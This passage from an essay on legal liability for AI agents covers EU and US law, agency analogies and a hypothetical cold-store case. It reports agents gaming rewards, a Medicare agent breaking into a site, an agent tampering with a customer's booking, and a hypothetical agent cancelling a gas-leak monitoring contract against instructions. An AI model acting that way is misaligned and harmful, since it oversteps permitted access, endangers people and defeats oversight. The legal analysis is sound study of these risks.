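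How much foreseeability helps a developer will depend on how broadly a court describes the harm, as it did in the cases about the exploding lamp and the asbestos cover. The Assembly committee describes a system that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, trained to play a boat-racing game. The system was rewarded for points, so instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a harbour collecting them, crashing and catching fire as it went. Developers have known of such examples for years, so they can hardly say they never expected an agent to pursue its reward in an unwanted way. But a developer could admit this and still deny that it should have expected a booking assistant to tamper with another customer's place.

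### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is more favourable to injured people. The EU adopted it in 2024 to replace a 1985 law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

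Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour does harm. Under AB 316, a developer may still argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable. That argument is a much weaker defence in Europe, because the developer chose to sell a product that could behave unexpectedly. The directive also treats a company that substantially modifies someone else's system as a manufacturer.

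The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she makes her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The preamble adds that a claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make the proof difficult. The company can rebut these presumptions.

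The developer's best remaining argument may be the state-of-the-art defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, whatever the company itself knew. The relevant period lasts as long as the product remains under the company's control, which can include the years in which it supplies updates. Developers will say that no known test reliably predicts what an agent will do, and Anthropic calls this an open research problem. But after its incidents, Anthropic built tests that reproduced the behaviour. A claimant would argue that a defect was discoverable all along if a company could find it within weeks of looking.

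The directive leaves out much of the harm that agents do. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't by itself cover a lost place at the gym, an overpriced plane ticket or discrimination. The Medicare breach also falls outside it.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. For losses that the product rules don't cover, people now depend on the law of each member state.

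Two US bills introduced in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or missing warnings. Deployers could also be liable, for example if they had substantially changed the system. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from certain suits over mistakes their systems make when professionals such as doctors use them for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how it built and instructed the system. The bill therefore places responsibility on the professional, who is supposed to check the system's answer but has no say over the rewards used in training.

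### Is an agent like an employee?

If a delivery driver runs someone over at work, the employer pays, even if it had told the driver to slow down. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from comparisons like this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal wrongs depend on intent, and an AI system has no intentions that a court could examine. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the people and companies behind it by objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that replacing a human worker with a machine doesn't reduce the care a company owes.

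The comparison with employers gives a good answer to the claim that an agent went beyond its instructions. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of a rogue AI would say that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. Employers sometimes escape liability this way, for instance if a driver crashes on a private trip. But the Medicare agent broke into the site to do the research it had been given, and employers are often liable for wrongs that workers commit to get the job done.

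Treating an AI agent like an employee works less well for deciding what counts as a mistake. An employer is generally liable only if the employee did something wrong, which a court judges against how a reasonable person would have behaved. An agent may make fewer mistakes than a person overall but still make some that no person would. If a court judges each act separately, the developer could often lose even when the agent is safer than any human clerk. Comparing average error rates instead would leave the victim of a bizarre mistake with no compensation.

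People normally control those who act for them through pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that these work poorly on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which can act very fast and on a huge scale. He wants measures such as identifiers and activity records, so that others can tell what an agent did and for whom. His argument also counts against putting all the responsibility on users. Unlike an employer, who can change a commission that leads a salesman to cheat, the user of an agent can't change the rewards its developer used in training.

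In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that developers of especially risky AI pay for the harm it causes even when they are not at fault. American law already imposes this strict liability for blasting with explosives. Weil is most concerned about disasters so large that no company could pay for them, because the threat of damages a company can't pay does little to deter it. He would therefore add punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to a disaster, even if the company hadn't been malicious or reckless.

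Suppose releasing an agent carries a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Each risk has an expected loss of $1 million, but the company expects to pay only for the first. If a court adds $10 million in punitive damages whenever the accident happens, the company's expected payment rises by another $1 million. The company then has a reason to take both risks into account.

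The sum depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 instead, the punitive damages should be $100 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates. Heavy damages for near misses might also discourage companies from publishing reports like Anthropic's.

Others would keep to ordinary negligence law. Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) argues that negligence law directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems and to what they should do differently. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution doesn't have to pay for an accident it couldn't prevent. The approach suits the 2026 break-ins, where someone should have taken the obvious and easy precaution of checking that the test environment was offline. It is harder to apply to a developer that tested its agent carefully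 and released it to ordinary customers, because the industry has no settled standard for how to train an agent or how much testing is enough.

### The cancelled alarm

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a cold store chilled with ammonia, a poisonous gas. A manager tells an AI agent to cut running costs by 10 per cent and gives it the power to cancel contracts. Under one contract, listed in the accounts as "remote telemetry", the company pays an outside firm $40,000 a year to watch the gas sensors overnight and call if they detect a leak. The agent cancels this contract. Three weeks later ammonia escapes during a night shift, nobody calls, and a worker suffers permanent lung damage.

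Suppose that in training the developer gave the agent 1 point for every $1,000 it saved and took away 20 points if it cancelled a safety service. Cancelling a contract like this one would have earned 40 − 20 = 20 points, so training favoured it. The metric was misspecified because the penalty was too small. With a penalty of 100, cancelling would have scored 40 − 100 = −60, and training would have discouraged it.

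But perhaps the penalty was 100, and every safety contract in the practice tasks had the word "safety" or "alarm" in its name. The agent could then have learned to keep contracts with those words instead of working out what each one was for. It would have scored well in training, then cancelled "remote telemetry" the first time it encountered that contract. In that case the metric was sound and the agent misgeneralised.

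Someone who blames the metric needs the developer's reward records to tell these two versions apart. The worker's lawyers would want to know the size of the penalty, who chose it and whether anyone had suggested a larger one. Ideally the developer would retrain the agent with a penalty of 100 and see whether it left the contract alone. The cold store also chose a goal, since its manager asked only for a 10 per cent saving. In a real agent, the penalty would be one of many rewards from unrelated tasks, and the search for a cause might end as Anthropic's did, with no single cause identified.

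The developer would argue that the learned behaviour was not its fault. In California it couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could present its test results to show that the harm was unforeseeable. Suppose it had run 3,000 tests and the agent had never cancelled a safety contract. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n tests without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 1,000. At that rate, the agent would cancel about 20 safety contracts if 20,000 customers each had one. This estimate assumes that the tests resembled real accounts. If every safety contract in the tests was clearly labelled, the worker's lawyers would ask why the developer hadn't tested any without clear labels.

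The developer would also blame the cold store. If the developer had told customers in its manual to require approval for every cancellation, and the manager had switched approval off, much of the fault would move to the cold store as the manager's employer. But if the manager had also written "leave anything to do with safety alone" in the agent's instructions, that fault could move back to the developer, because the cold store could argue that it had set a reasonable limit and the agent had ignored it.

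If the company answers for the result, the worker has much less to prove. She has to show that the agent cancelled the contract, which its log can prove. She also has to show that a telephone call would have got her out in time, and the sensor readings and the monitoring firm's past response times can help with that. Under the EU's new directive, she could claim against the developer for her injury, and a court might presume that the agent was defective if she showed that a defect was likely. The cold store couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its spoiled food.

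| Position | What it would mean here | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The metric is to blame | The penalty was too small, or the manager's goal was too crude | Reward records, the manager's instructions, a retraining experiment |
| A learned behaviour is not the company's wrong | The agent misread a contract in a way that nobody could expect | Test results, warnings to customers, approval settings |
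| The company answers for the result | The agent cancelled a service that would have protected the worker | Action logs, sensor readings, the monitoring firm's response times |

Even if the worker wins without explaining the agent's behaviour, the developer and the cold store still have to settle who pays. The reward records and the manager's instructions matter again in that dispute, unless the contract between the two companies already decides it. Many software suppliers limit what they owe business customers, so the cold store might end up paying for a penalty it never knew about.

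The most useful experiment would be the kind that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5. Engineers could restart the agent just before it cancelled the contract and change one thing at a time, such as the contract's name, "remote telemetry", or the wording of the manager's instruction. If the agent kept the contract when the name included "alarm", that would be good evidence of misgeneralisation. If it cancelled the contract under any name, the penalty would again look like the cause. But the engineers would need the full log and the same version of the model, and by the time the worker sued, the developer might have replaced that version and the cold store might have deleted the log.
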